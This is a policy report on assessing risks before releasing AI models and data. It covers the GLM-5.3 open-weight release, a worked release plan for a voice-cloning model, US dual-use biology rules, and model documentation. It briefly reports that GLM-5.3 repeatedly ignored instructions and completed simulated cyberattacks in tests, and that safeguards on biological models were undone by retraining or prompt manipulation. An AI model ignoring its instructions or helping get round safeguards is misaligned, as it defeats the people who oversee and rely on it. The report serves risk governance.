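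Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, while accepting that it also helps defenders. Cornelißen is less worried. The smallest compressed copy of the model takes up 217 gigabytes, and a computer costing just over €10,000 can barely load a medium-sized one. Cornelißen argues that anyone who can afford such a computer could already have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. This argument is weakened by the fact, which Cornelißen acknowledges, that commercial providers can refuse requests and close accounts. If the safeguards on commercial models work as well as Anthropic's tests suggest, a criminal would find the $20 subscription a poor substitute for GLM-5.3.

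The delay was still an improvement on earlier practice. Z.AI's documentation for GLM-4.5, a year earlier, mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard that Casper and colleagues looked for. A researcher at Concordia AI told reporters that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as the reason for delaying open weights. (Concordia AI later wrote its risk framework together with Z.AI, and the framework presents this release as an example of staged access.)

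Two weeks was probably enough for software makers to write some patches but too short for most users to install them. Anthropic gave defenders a longer head start with Claude Mythos Preview by sharing it with selected partners roughly four months before the GLM-5.3 weights came out. The partners found more than 10,000 flaws. A better plan for GLM-5.3 would have linked the release date to the share of serious flaws that software makers had fixed, with two weeks as the minimum.

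### Code and data

The simplest measure for code is to leave out the harmful component. The speech group can publish its work without the clip-cutting script. Code repositories normally keep earlier versions of files, so deleting the script isn't enough. Someone outside the group should download the repository and look for the script.

Withholding code usually gives only temporary protection. The group estimated that its code would save a competent programmer about three months, so if it withholds the training code, it should decide what it wants to happen in those months. For example, it could warn banks and telephone companies and give them sample recordings to test their checks on. A warning helps only if the recipients can act on it. Withholding code also makes the research harder to verify, though the group could let a reviewer run the code on the group's computers.

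For data, the usual measures are access agreements and redaction, which means removing details that identify people or make misuse easier. To test the redaction, the group could ask an outsider to try to identify 50 people from their redacted records. Even if the outsider identifies none, the share of people who can be identified could still be as high as 6% at 95% confidence, which is more than 100 of the 2,000 volunteers. A more basic problem with speech is that cutting out names and addresses leaves the voice, which a fraudster could copy.

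An access agreement is therefore a better choice for these recordings. It would name the researcher and the purpose, forbid passing the data on, and set a date for deletion. The group would have more control if approved researchers sent in their programs and received only the results. The group should also ask the volunteers to renew their consent.

### What a licence can enforce

A licence sets conditions on using a model but doesn't change what the model can do. It works best against organisations that are easy to find and have something to lose. GLM-5.3's licence allows nearly any use, but a business that hosts models for others and takes in more than $10 billion in twelve months, counting affiliated companies, must pass a security review by Z.AI before using the model commercially. Z.AI could enforce this because few companies are that large and all of them are easy to find. The clause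 doesn't apply to smaller hosting companies or to people who run the model themselves, some of whom may be much less careful.

A ban on fraud in the speech group's licence would give a hosting site a clear reason to remove a copy advertised for impersonation, and it might make a legitimate app company hesitate. It would not deter a gang already breaking the criminal law, and its benefits can fade as the model spreads. Tse and colleagues report that when people modify a model and upload the result, the original restrictions don't reliably go with it, so a later user may never see them.

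Casper and colleagues found that some major developers of open-weight models have terms that hinder good-faith safety research. A licence with use restrictions should therefore expressly permit such research, including attempts to break the model's safeguards.

### What remains possible after release

Even with a plan, developers cannot retrieve published weights, observe what people do with them in private, cut off a particular abuser, or make everyone install a corrected version, though they can still do some monitoring.

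A developer can check public copies of its model for missing safeguards or harmful advertising. Hugging Face, for example, listed 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 and 3 that somebody had trained further. It also counted 410,074 downloads in a month, but that figure doesn't measure the number of users, and the list leaves out private copies.

Outsiders can keep testing the weights after they are published. In October the security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios at least once, the company's best recorded result for an openly available model. In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). These findings came two months after the weights were published, so they can inform only the next release and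 defenders' work.

**Abuse of similar models.** Companies that host similar models can see how criminals try to use them. Tse and colleagues suggest using those patterns to infer what people may be doing with downloaded copies, and sharing warnings between developers.

A developer can build a hidden signal, or watermark, into a model's weights or output to help identify copies. Casper and colleagues warn that ordinary modifications can make current output watermarks undetectable. Other techniques can infer which model a copy descends from, but checking all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons.

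The contact for reports of misuse may be the most useful channel for a small group, because a bank or a victim will often learn of the misuse long before the developer does. The plan should specify who reads the reports and how quickly they must respond.

### A plan for the voice-cloning model

The speech group decides to publish its paper, give the weights and inference code to eight clinics, and keep everything else private for now. A real plan would name people instead of listing only their roles, as this invented example does.

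| Risk | Measure | Owner and date | Test | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone fraud | Only clinics that sign an agreement receive the model; each copy has its own hidden mark | Head of the group, 1 March | An outsider applies under a false clinic name; a colleague tries to identify five altered copies | A copy on a public site; a bank reports cloned voices in either smaller language |
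| False emergency calls | Clinics create a voice only with the patient present | Clinic coordinator, 1 March | Unannounced check of two clinics' records by 1 June | A voice with no matching patient |
| Cloning of volunteers | Recordings stay on university computers; the group asks all 2,000 volunteers for fresh consent | Data manager, 1 February | A colleague tries to copy a recording out | A recording appears elsewhere; a volunteer complains |
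| Easier collection of voices | Remove the clip-cutting script and its earlier versions | Programmer, 1 February | An outsider searches the repository | Somebody publishes a similar script for this model |
| Misread medicine dose | The device shows the text and repeats every number | Clinic coordinator, 15 February | 300 spoken doses with no wrong number | Any report of a wrong dose |

- **Contact:** one public address, which the head and the programmer read every working day.
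- **Stop:** if a copy leaks, the group stops all transfers that day, asks hosting sites to remove the copy, and warns banks within 24 hours.
- **Widen:** on 1 September, the group considers publishing an English-only version. An outside reviewer must agree, and the version must fool no more telephone listeners than the best free tool does.

The limit of eight clinics is based on the leak estimate. If every leak led to fraud, eight clinics would keep the yearly chance of fraud below 10% and the fraud score at 6. Twelve clinics would raise the likelihood rating to 3 and the score to 9, which would send the plan to an outside reviewer.

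Publishing an English-only version and giving patients the full model through a clinic would ease the conflict between patients' needs and the risk of fraud in the two smaller languages. The evidence on filtering training data gives some reason to think this could work, but it comes from research on language models and biological knowledge, not voice models. A model trained only on English might still copy voices well in other languages, so the group has to test this before it publishes anything.

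Under this plan, patients without a participating clinic don't benefit, and other researchers can't fully check the paper's results. The group also has to keep answering messages and visiting clinics after its grant ends, so it should set aside money for that work before the first transfer. If a clinic leaks the file, anyone who finds it can use the full model, including its two smaller languages. The group should therefore warn banks in the countries where those languages are spoken before 1 March, without waiting for a leak.

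## What can be learned from risk review in biology?

For more than a decade, some biologists in the United States have worked under a rule much like the one proposed for AI. If their research could make a dangerous pathogen more harmful, they must assess the risk before they start and write a plan to reduce it. The government has rewritten the rule twice since 2024, and the two versions handle the same problems differently. Neither requires much of a team that builds a biological AI model but doesn't work with pathogens.

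### The process under the 2024 policy

Dual-use research of concern is the official name for biological research whose results somebody could misuse, with little or no modification, to seriously threaten public health, agriculture or national security. Under earlier rules, the National Institutes of Health required institutions to review only work with 15 listed agents and toxins. In May 2024, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* extended review to many more agents and toxins.

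Most covered work had to match both a list of agents and a list of nine results. The agents included every pathogen and toxin whose possession US law already restricts, every pathogen in the highest of four risk groups, and most of those in the next group down. The results included making a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, resist treatment or escape standard tests. The institution or the funder also had to judge that the work met the definition of dual-use research of concern.

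The policy required stricter review for research on pandemic pathogens. This part of the policy covered any work likely to make a pathogen better at causing a human pandemic, and work with eradicated viruses such as smallpox. It did not use a fixed list of pathogens.

The policy laid down this order of events:

1. The lead scientist compares the project with the agents and results, and tells the funder in the proposal if it may be covered.
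2. If the funder is considering paying for the work, it notifies the scientist's institution. A committee of at least five people there checks the scientist's answer, and members who are involved in the project step aside.
3. If the committee agrees that the policy covers the work, it assesses the risks and benefits with the scientist and drafts a risk mitigation plan. It has 90 days to send the plan to the funder.
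4. The funder decides whether the benefits justify the risks, and approves the plan or asks for changes. For pandemic pathogens, a panel from the funder's parent department advises it first. The panel's officials must come from offices that don't report to the head of the agency that would pay.
5. The covered experiments start only after approval. The scientist reports on them once or twice a year, and the committee reviews the plan at least yearly. If an ordinary project unexpectedly starts to look like a covered one, work stops until it has gone through the same review.

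Any project the policy covers needs a plan, and nobody calculates a score. Most of the effort therefore goes into deciding what the policy covers, which depends on what scientists can "reasonably anticipate". Under the policy's definition, experts in the field must think the result has a "non-trivial likelihood", so results that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. The severity override for AI releases could use the same test.

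Two other features are worth copying. The plan has to cover how the scientists will communicate their results as well as how they will do the experiments, so they think about publication before they have results. For pandemic pathogens, reviewers also ask whether a safer method would answer the same question equally well. The AI release form has a question about narrower releases but none about safer models. The speech group's model needs only ten seconds of speech from any source. The group might instead have built one that needs ten minutes of clear speech recorded in person. Many patients could still provide that much, but a fraudster who wanted to imitate a pensioner's grandchild would struggle to get it.

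### What is in force in December 2026

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order calling for its replacement and suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. Within days, NIH withdrew its version of the policy and stopped new applications for such research, as set out in its *Implementation Update*. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes the policy as introduced "and then quickly rescinded".

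The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026 and is now in force.

| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered work | Listed agents with listed results; pandemic pathogens | Any biological agent, if the work could produce one of seven results and seriously harm society |
| First assessment | Lead scientist, then the institution's committee | The same, with a written statement from the scientist before every federal proposal |
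| Outside review | The funder, with a department panel for pandemic pathogens | One body of officials and specialists for the whole government |
| Result | Covered work can go ahead with an approved plan | Dangerous gain-of-function research gets no federal money; borderline work can go ahead if reviewers find that it falls outside that definition |
| Purpose of the plan | Make covered research safer | Keep borderline research from becoming prohibited research |
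| Check on scientists who answer "no" | The funder can ask for more information | Random audits of up to 25% of such answers a year |
| Penalty | Loss of funding | Loss of funding, and up to five years without federal money for life sciences |

In 2024 the plan was a set of conditions for doing risky work, but by 2026 it had become a set of changes and safeguards that keep a project out of the forbidden category. The 2026 policy expressly rules out using the plan to allow dangerous research. An AI publication rule needs the 2024 kind of plan for most releases, because the rule is meant to let them go ahead with precautions. The 2026 kind is closer to DeepSeek's option of removing a dangerous capability before publishing the rest of a model.

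The audits are the best idea in the 2026 policy. They can reveal dangers that the trigger missed, just as a conference could randomly check submissions that its screen has cleared. If the review body does as many audits as the policy allows, a scientist who wrongly answers "no" has a one-in-four chance of being audited that year.

It isn't clear that the new system is working yet. On 28 July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept all projects flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency issues its own requirements. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed them as paused. One section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to publish their guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. Unless NIH has acted since September, some of these projects have been waiting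 for about a year and a half.

Opinions of the 2026 wording differ. ASPR, the federal health-preparedness office, calls it "a single, clear standard" in its summary of the policy (2026). But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that vague wording will make it harder to know what the government will fund. This is probably because the policy moved away from lists. A scientist could check an agent against the 2024 list in minutes, but what counts as "significant negative societal consequences" is a matter of opinion until somebody publishes examples.

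### How well has it worked?

There is little public evidence on whether any of these policies has prevented harm. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the federal panel set up under a 2017 policy reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. It adds that the panel never saw some coronavirus experiments in Wuhan that it should have reviewed. The low number of reviews could mean that very few projects were dangerous enough to need one, or that the people responsible for referring projects didn't refer them. An outsider can't tell which from the number alone.

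The policies also leave out most private research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory safety, except for the program that restricts certain agents and toxins. Other oversight depends largely on conditions attached to federal funding. Under the 2026 policy, an institution that receives federal life-science funding must check all its life-science research, including projects funded by private donors. The government only "strongly encourages" companies without such funding to do the same.

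### Does the policy reach computational work?

The 2024 policy encouraged institutions to review computational models that could directly enable someone to design an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent. It also encouraged them to write a plan, where appropriate, for sharing the results and data responsibly. The policy was voluntary on these points, but close to the proposed rule for AI.

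The 2026 policy contains no such encouragement. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology.

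The policy does apply when a proposal includes making a computer-designed agent. A laboratory may therefore need review before building a virus from a model's design, but the team that trained the model can post its weights without review. A separate draft biosafety policy from NIH (2026), open for comment until October, doesn't require review of that release either, because it covers research in laboratory settings.

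One argument for the distinction is that a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. But the government would be reviewing one laboratory's use of a model that thousands of other people could have downloaded, many of them not subject to US funding conditions.

### Why some researchers want mandatory evaluation

Several researchers have proposed ways to bring biological AI models under review. These models are trained on large amounts of biological data, such as gene sequences and protein structures, or can manipulate that kind of data in useful ways. The three main proposals come largely from the same group at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, so their agreement is not independent support.

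In *AI and biosecurity* (2024), Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues proposed that governments require certain biological models to pass an evaluation before release. They welcomed the promises many developers had already made to evaluate their own models, but gave three reasons why these would not be enough: academics are under pressure to publish quickly, most model developers know little about biosecurity, and there is no agreed standard method. They also pointed out that society doesn't rely on voluntary promises for the safe handling of live Ebola virus.

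Later evidence gives their argument some support. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological AI models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse. They also say that most such models pose no substantial risk, so the share of dangerous models with safeguards would be more informative. A standard assessment is one way to measure that share.

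Bloomfield and colleagues wanted the requirement to cover only two kinds of model. The first is trained on very large quantities of biological data using more than 10^26 computing operations. The second is trained with less computing, but on especially sensitive data that few people can obtain, such as new data linking the genes of viruses to their ability to spread.

The computing threshold would catch very few biological models. A 2023 executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, required developers to report biological models at a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations. The data criterion would probably catch most of the models that need review, because it could identify a small model with dangerous knowledge.

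Under the proposal, a federal agency would test covered models and could restrict access to them, with a presumption in favour of openness. It would set its thresholds before seeing the results. Evaluators would use harmless organisms as substitutes, because making a pandemic virus to test whether a model can design one would be reckless. The requirement would apply regardless of who paid for the model, which addresses the largest gap in existing policies.

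A US law would still miss many developers. Bloomfield and colleagues found that 42% of 59 publications on biological models had no author working in the United States. However, 18 of the 20 models trained with the most computing had a US author, so a law aimed at the largest models would miss fewer of the developers it targets.

### Capabilities in place of lists

Evaluators also have to decide what to test for. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, recommend testing what a model enables people to do, regardless of the pathogen. They match each experimental result that concerns the government, such as increased transmissibility, with an AI capability that could help someone achieve it. When they wrote, researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of their examples, which involved designing viral variants that escape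 immunity.

Pannu and colleagues object to lists because biotechnology increasingly combines parts of different organisms. A new construct might be dangerous without being on any list, and a list can make people less watchful for what it leaves out. They accept that lists are clearer and easier to follow, and would keep them for controlling physical organisms.

They would also give priority to capabilities that could contribute to pandemics, even though ordinary biosafety work focuses more on smaller, more common accidents. This makes sense when evaluators have little time and the worst outcome is far worse than the rest. It would be a poor model for AI publication as a whole, because reviewers with this priority would ignore the speech group, whose work could not cause a pandemic.

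The confusion over the 2026 policy suggests that dropping lists causes problems, at least until there is guidance. A capability description followed by a few dated examples would give developers something to check quickly and a reason to keep thinking if none of the examples fits.

### Review when the project asks for money

Hanke and colleagues argue that many biological models should be reviewed before anyone builds them, because review just before release comes too late. Their main reason is that developers usually know from the start what such a model is for. For example, researchers built EVEScape to predict which mutations would let a virus evade the immune system. A funder reading the proposal could see both the value for vaccines and the possible misuse. By contrast, the dangerous abilities of a general-purpose chatbot emerge without anyone planning them.

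Funders are well placed to ask for a risk assessment and management plan because they see the proposal while the design can still change. The developer can then easily leave out sensitive training data, budget for testing, or arrange a secure way to share the model. Hanke and colleagues think this is also fairer to scientists than surprising them with heavy requirements when they try to publish.

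Their review has five parts:

- **Trigger.** The project needs review if its developers can reasonably expect a capability of concern, or if they plan to train on sensitive biological data.
- **Risk.** Reviewers consider how severe and how likely each capability is, how many pathogens it applies to, whether it goes beyond existing public models, and how openly the developers want to release it.
- **Benefit.** Developers describe a specific near-term use in public health and when they expect it. Reviewers also ask whether a less dangerous approach could achieve the same benefit.
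- **Combined judgement.** Reviewers weigh the two, using both scores and written reasons.
- **Mitigation.** They recommend measures in proportion to the risk. As a last resort, they can recommend that nobody build the model.

Hanke and colleagues leave the scores for future expert groups to develop. They want the process to be voluntary until trials show that it works, then mandatory for models that could contribute to a pandemic. To make decisions more consistent, they suggest two independent reviewers for each case and an anonymous public register of past decisions. Such a register would be valuable for AI releases too, since a small group filling in its first form can't see how others answered.

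They acknowledge the hardest problem themselves, which is that an academic would have to flag their own project, knowing that this could delay or endanger its funding. Funders can catch some omissions when they read proposals, but many lack the expertise. Strict review in one country could also move the work to another. Purposes are also much less clear for biological foundation models, because developers train them for many tasks at once and others then adapt them.

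Review at the funding stage therefore can't replace an assessment before release, because the model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. Hanke and colleagues address this with advance commitments. For example, a developer might promise to give only approved users access to the model if tests later show a certain ability. This is a good way to connect the two stages, because the developer commits to a decision before it knows the result or faces pressure to publish.

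Some funders have taken steps in this direction. In 2025, UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, named AI in work on pathogens and toxins as a possible misuse risk, but it relies mostly on researchers and institutions to govern themselves. Several funders have joined a compact run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, and promised to review biosecurity before awarding grants. When Hanke and colleagues wrote, the guidance for those reviews did not yet cover computational work.

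### Controlling data and access

In Hanke and colleagues' scheme, a plan to train a model on sensitive data triggers a review. Data counts as sensitive if it is above level 0 on a five-tier scale of biosecurity data levels. Researchers including Bloomfield and Hanke developed the scale after more than 100 scientists called in 2025 for controls on data that could give AI models harmful biological abilities. It sorts datasets from 0 to 4 by how much they could help a model do something dangerous, and each higher tier has stricter access controls.

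A developer can look up a data level, so it is easier to apply than a forecast of what a model will be able to do. But it is only a proxy, and it can do little about data already on public websites. It would work best for new measurements that one laboratory holds and hasn't yet shared.

NTI has published a framework for managed access, a form of gated access that can have several tiers. Hanke and colleagues describe stricter checks on users' identity and purpose, and more secure computers, as the potential for misuse rises. At the most secure tier, researchers might run their programs on a protected system and take away only results that a custodian has reviewed. Health researchers already work this way with patient records.

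### Evo 2

The Arc Institute and its partners made Evo 2, a model trained on the genomes of living things. Although no law or funder required it, they left some viral data out of the training to make the model less useful for designing dangerous viruses. According to Hanke and colleagues, the omission made the model worse at tasks related to misuse while preserving its general abilities.

Hanke and colleagues report that people can undo this protection by training an open model on the missing data, and in some cases by manipulating their prompts. This had already happened to the original Evo, whose training data also left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Bloomfield and colleagues note that other scientists trained it on human viruses within weeks of its release. Those viruses were from a harmless family, and the scientists did nothing wrong.

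The result is less encouraging than those for filtered language models, which resisted relearning for thousands of steps. Excluding the data still has some value, since a misuser now needs the right data and some skill. But a plan for an open-weight biological model shouldn't rely on filtering alone.

### What journals have done

For more than twenty years, biology journals have had to consider whether some research is too risky to publish. In late 2011 a federal advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave details out of two papers on how bird flu might spread between mammals. The board accepted revised versions the following March, and both journals published them.

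The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes many journals in the field, has a committee that reviews manuscripts with dual-use concerns. The committee has asked authors for changes rather than rejecting their papers. This could mean that careful editing usually solves the problem, or that the committee's standard is too low to stop anything. Rejection may also protect less than it appears to, because by the time a manuscript arrives, the experiment is over and the authors have probably told colleagues about it.

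Under the 2026 policy, journals "could consider" stricter review for potentially dangerous work, but they don't have to. If a journal asks for details, the authors must describe their precautions. The funder's mitigation plan can also require scientists to alert a journal before they submit.

Editing works less well for a model than for a paper, because model weights contain no equivalent of the paragraph about method that an editor can ask an author to remove. Many biological models also bypass journals, because developers often post them with open weights and no peer review. Machine-learning conferences face similar difficulties on a much larger scale.

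### Does the comparison hold?

The comparison between biology and AI is weakest on physical control. Someone who wants to misuse a paper about a virus needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and each of these gives other people a chance to notice. Laboratories can also account for dangerous samples and destroy them, which the 2024 policy required once the samples were no longer needed, but nobody can account for or destroy every copy of a published model.

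Biological AI models fall between the two. Their designs do no harm until somebody makes them, usually with DNA ordered from a supplier, so screening those orders provides a second, though imperfect, chance to prevent harm. Hanke and colleagues cite experiments in which AI-designed variants of proteins got past screening software until its makers updated it, though the variants didn't work well enough in the laboratory. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points to another weakness, which is that the policy doesn't cover people without federal grants.

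Voice cloning has no equivalent of a DNA supplier, who can refuse a suspicious order. A fraudster with a cloned voice needs only a telephone, and the person who answers is the last one who can stop the fraud. A publication rule for voice-cloning models therefore has to rely more on the decision to release, because there are fewer opportunities to stop the harm afterwards.

Funders also have less financial influence over AI than over biology. Losing federal grants for five years could end a virologist's career but would hardly affect a company that builds large models with investors' money. Bloomfield and colleagues expected companies to build a growing share of the leading biological models too.

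The other main difference is that AI models can be general-purpose tools. Reviewers can discuss a virologist's proposal for a particular experiment on a particular agent, but the developer of a large language model can't list everything people will do with it. Bloomfield and colleagues note that such models are increasingly useful in biology too. Review at the funding stage would miss abilities that emerge during training, so testing before release matters more for these models.

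But many AI models are not general-purpose. The speech group knew from its first grant application that it was building a tool to copy people's voices, just as the EVEScape team knew that it was predicting viral escape. A funder could have used a one-page form to ask about the 2,000 volunteers before the group recorded them. The group could then have explained the risk of voice cloning in one paragraph of the consent form. Now it has to find every volunteer and ask for consent again.

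The US government announced its suspension of a loosely defined category of biology research more than a year before the replacement policy, and even then the guidance was still to come. In the meantime, researchers in that category could neither continue their projects nor find out what they would have to do to continue. A funder or conference that wants AI developers to write management plans should have the form, worked examples and reviewers ready before the requirement starts. Otherwise, the requirement will in effect ban any project that triggers a review.

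## How would it fit with dataset and model documentation?

Many AI developers already write a standard document for each dataset or model they publish. A datasheet describes how a dataset was made, what it contains and how people should use it. A model card briefly describes a model's intended uses, performance and limits. These documents contain many of the facts a risk assessment needs, so a developer who filled them in carefully could reuse much of that work. But they contain little about who might misuse a release or how, and most published model cards contain no original text about risk.

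### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) groups its questions into seven sections that cover a dataset from the first idea to its maintenance after release.

| Section | What the creators explain | Questions that bear on risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset and who paid for it | None directly |
| Composition | What each record contains, with errors and gaps | Is any of it confidential, offensive or sensitive? Could somebody identify individuals? |
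| Collection | How they got the data, and from whom | Did people know and agree? Can they withdraw consent? |
| Preprocessing | How they cleaned and labelled the data | Did they keep the raw data? Is the cleaning software available? |
| Uses | Past and possible tasks | Could a use treat people unfairly or harm them? Which tasks are unsuitable? |
| Distribution | Who will receive the data, how, and under what licence | Do export controls or other legal limits apply? |
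| Maintenance | Who hosts and corrects the data | How can users reach that person and learn about corrections? |

Gebru and colleagues recommend that dataset creators read every question before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. One of the collection questions is whether people can withdraw their consent for certain uses only. The speech group could have offered its volunteers that choice from the start.

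A datasheet can also encourage a group to publish too much. A complete answer to the question about cleaning software would have directed readers to the speech group's clip-cutting script.

*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) provides a similar template with a box for unsuitable uses. The box is only for known ones, since nobody can list every possible use of a dataset. That is reasonable for documentation, but a risk assessment also has to cover misuses that nobody has tried yet.

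### Model cards

The model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, has nine sections. "Model details" covers the developer, date, version and licence. "Intended use" covers the expected users and the uses that are out of scope. "Factors" lists the groups of people and the conditions for which performance might differ. The next four sections cover the metrics, the evaluation data, the training data and the results. Developers should break down the results by group. The last two sections are "ethical considerations" and "caveats and recommendations".

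Model cards put most of their information about risk under ethical considerations. There, developers should try to identify who could be harmed and how likely and severe the harm would be, and list what they did to reduce it. This is nearly a whole risk assessment, but it leaves out the misuser's skill and money, what the release adds to existing tools, and whether the safeguards would still work after someone downloads the model. These omissions are understandable because Mitchell and colleagues were mainly concerned with models that work badly or unfairly for some people.

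### Records that software can read

Croissant is a format for describing a dataset in a file that software can read. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released it in 2024, and Hugging Face and other dataset sites support it. Its responsible-AI extension adds fields for how people collected and labelled the data, sensitive personal information, known biases, limitations, suitable uses and effects on society. A hosting site can therefore check automatically whether the limitations field is empty, or find every dataset listed as containing personal information.

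Checking whether an answer is meaningful is much harder than checking whether a field is filled in. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate machine-readable records for 97,940 models on Hugging Face. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 (0.2%) contained more than placeholder text. A site that checked only for empty fields would have accepted almost all of these descriptions.

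### The NIST draft

In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft standard for documenting datasets and models. The draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), provides a template with seven main fields for datasets and another with eight for models. The standard would be voluntary. NIST invited comments until 16 September and plans to send a final version to the US committee that works on international AI standards. The committee may or may not take it further.

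In the basic templates, the only compulsory field is the one that identifies the dataset or model. A more detailed version, the default profile, adds a field for risk and impact analysis. This field is compulsory for a dataset if somebody has publicly documented harm and traced it to that dataset or a similar one. In the same circumstances, it is only recommended for a model, so a developer could leave out the risks and still claim to follow the standard.

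A condition based on past harm works only for familiar dangers. Fraudsters have already used other voice-cloning models, so the draft would recommend that the speech group do a risk analysis. It would not have recommended one to the drug-discovery company whose software proposed toxic molecules in 2022, because nobody had reported harm from such a tool.

The draft also defines a model as its architecture and weights. This definition leaves out the filters that screen requests to a hosted model, as well as the code.

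Anyone can write another profile, which is the standard's most useful feature for a publication rule. A profile can add fields, make optional ones compulsory and specify what authors should omit. A group of conferences or hosting sites could therefore write a profile for releases that makes the risk analysis compulsory for every model and adds the missing fields on misusers and routes to harm. Developers would then maintain one document instead of two. The main drawback is that the standard isn't final and the international process could change it.

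### How people fill them in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) was the first large count of model cards, using data from October 2022. Of the 74,970 models then on Hugging Face, 32,111 had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% had a section on limitations.

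Later counts show no clear improvement. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 461,000 cards from July 2024. It searched for a wider range of headings, including bias, misuse and out-of-scope uses, but found them in only 14% of cards. In 96% of those, the risk text exactly duplicated another card's, leaving 2,672 distinct texts, or about one for every 170 cards.

Erfan and colleagues found that 17% of their records described limitations and 10% included a safety-risk assessment. They included only models with more than 100 downloads, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Their tool also detected no intended uses for any model. This is probably a fault in the tool, because other researchers have found intended-use sections in many cards.

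*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) found the most worrying trend when it compared model cards up to 2022 with cards up to 2024. The number with a risk heading rose about fourteenfold, from 4,546 to 64,116, but the number with substantive text under that heading rose only from 4,179 to 9,668. Hugging Face's standard template includes a risk heading with a placeholder beneath it, which many developers probably never replaced. A publication rule that only required a risk section could easily produce more sections with no substantive text.

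Cards for popular models do better. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that 12 of 18 covered intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. But covering a subject can mean mentioning it in one sentence. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards and found that developers often mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but rarely discussed them in depth.

For datasets, by contrast, creators fill in the sections on uses and motivation most completely and those on collection and processing least, according to *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025). Consent belongs under collection, so creators tend to neglect the section that matters most to the speech group's volunteers.

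Even a complete datasheet can contain little information. *The Prompt Report* (2024) includes one for a collection of research papers. It gives the answer "No" both to whether the data is unsuitable for any tasks and to whether outsiders will receive it, although a later answer allows anyone to use and modify the data. A list of papers is unlikely to cause much harm, but the same answers would be worthless in a datasheet for 900 hours of recorded voices.

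Lack of time doesn't explain much of this. For an experiment, a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Liang and colleagues then compared downloads with those of similar models. Downloads rose by 29% in one batch of 16 models, but the other batch of 26 showed no clear effect, perhaps because of the Thanksgiving holiday. Better documentation may attract some users, but the evidence is too weak to persuade a reluctant developer.

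### A tool that drafts the risk section

Developers may also leave the risk section blank because they find it hard to imagine what could go wrong. Rao and colleagues built RiskRAG to give them a first draft. The tool takes a description of a model and finds the cards of similar models and reports of real incidents. A language model then turns these into a prioritized list of risks, with examples of uses and ways to reduce each risk. RiskRAG draws on the 2,672 distinct texts and on 649 incidents in a public database.

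A total of 181 people took part in three studies.

| Study | Participants | What they did | Preferred RiskRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | 16 AI developers | Criticised five successive versions of a risk report | Not measured |
| Comparison | 50 AI developers | Asked a manager by email to approve a model for use in hiring; rated RiskRAG's report and an ordinary card's risk sections | 74% |
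| Choice of model | 38 AI developers, 40 designers, 37 media professionals | Chose between two models for describing photos or writing subtitles, read about the risks, and could then change their choice | 58%, 63% and 70% |

In the comparison study, developers rated RiskRAG 4.46 out of 5 on average for covering a wide range of risks, and ordinary cards 3.40. For giving clear ways to reduce the risks, they rated RiskRAG 4.08 and ordinary cards 3.08. RiskRAG was not significantly better on relevance to the task or on how easy the explanations were to understand.

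In the last study, developers and designers explained their choices significantly better after reading RiskRAG's reports, as judged by three of the paper's authors. The improvement among media professionals was not statistically significant. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading about the risks in either format. Confidence fell more with RiskRAG, though the difference between the formats was not significant, and Rao and colleagues think this was because RiskRAG made people more careful.

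These results are encouraging about presentation, but they give only indirect support for using such a tool before publication. The participants were deciding whether to use somebody else's model, not whether to release their own. Rao and colleagues also deliberately picked pairs of models with no right answer, so the study couldn't show whether anyone chose better.

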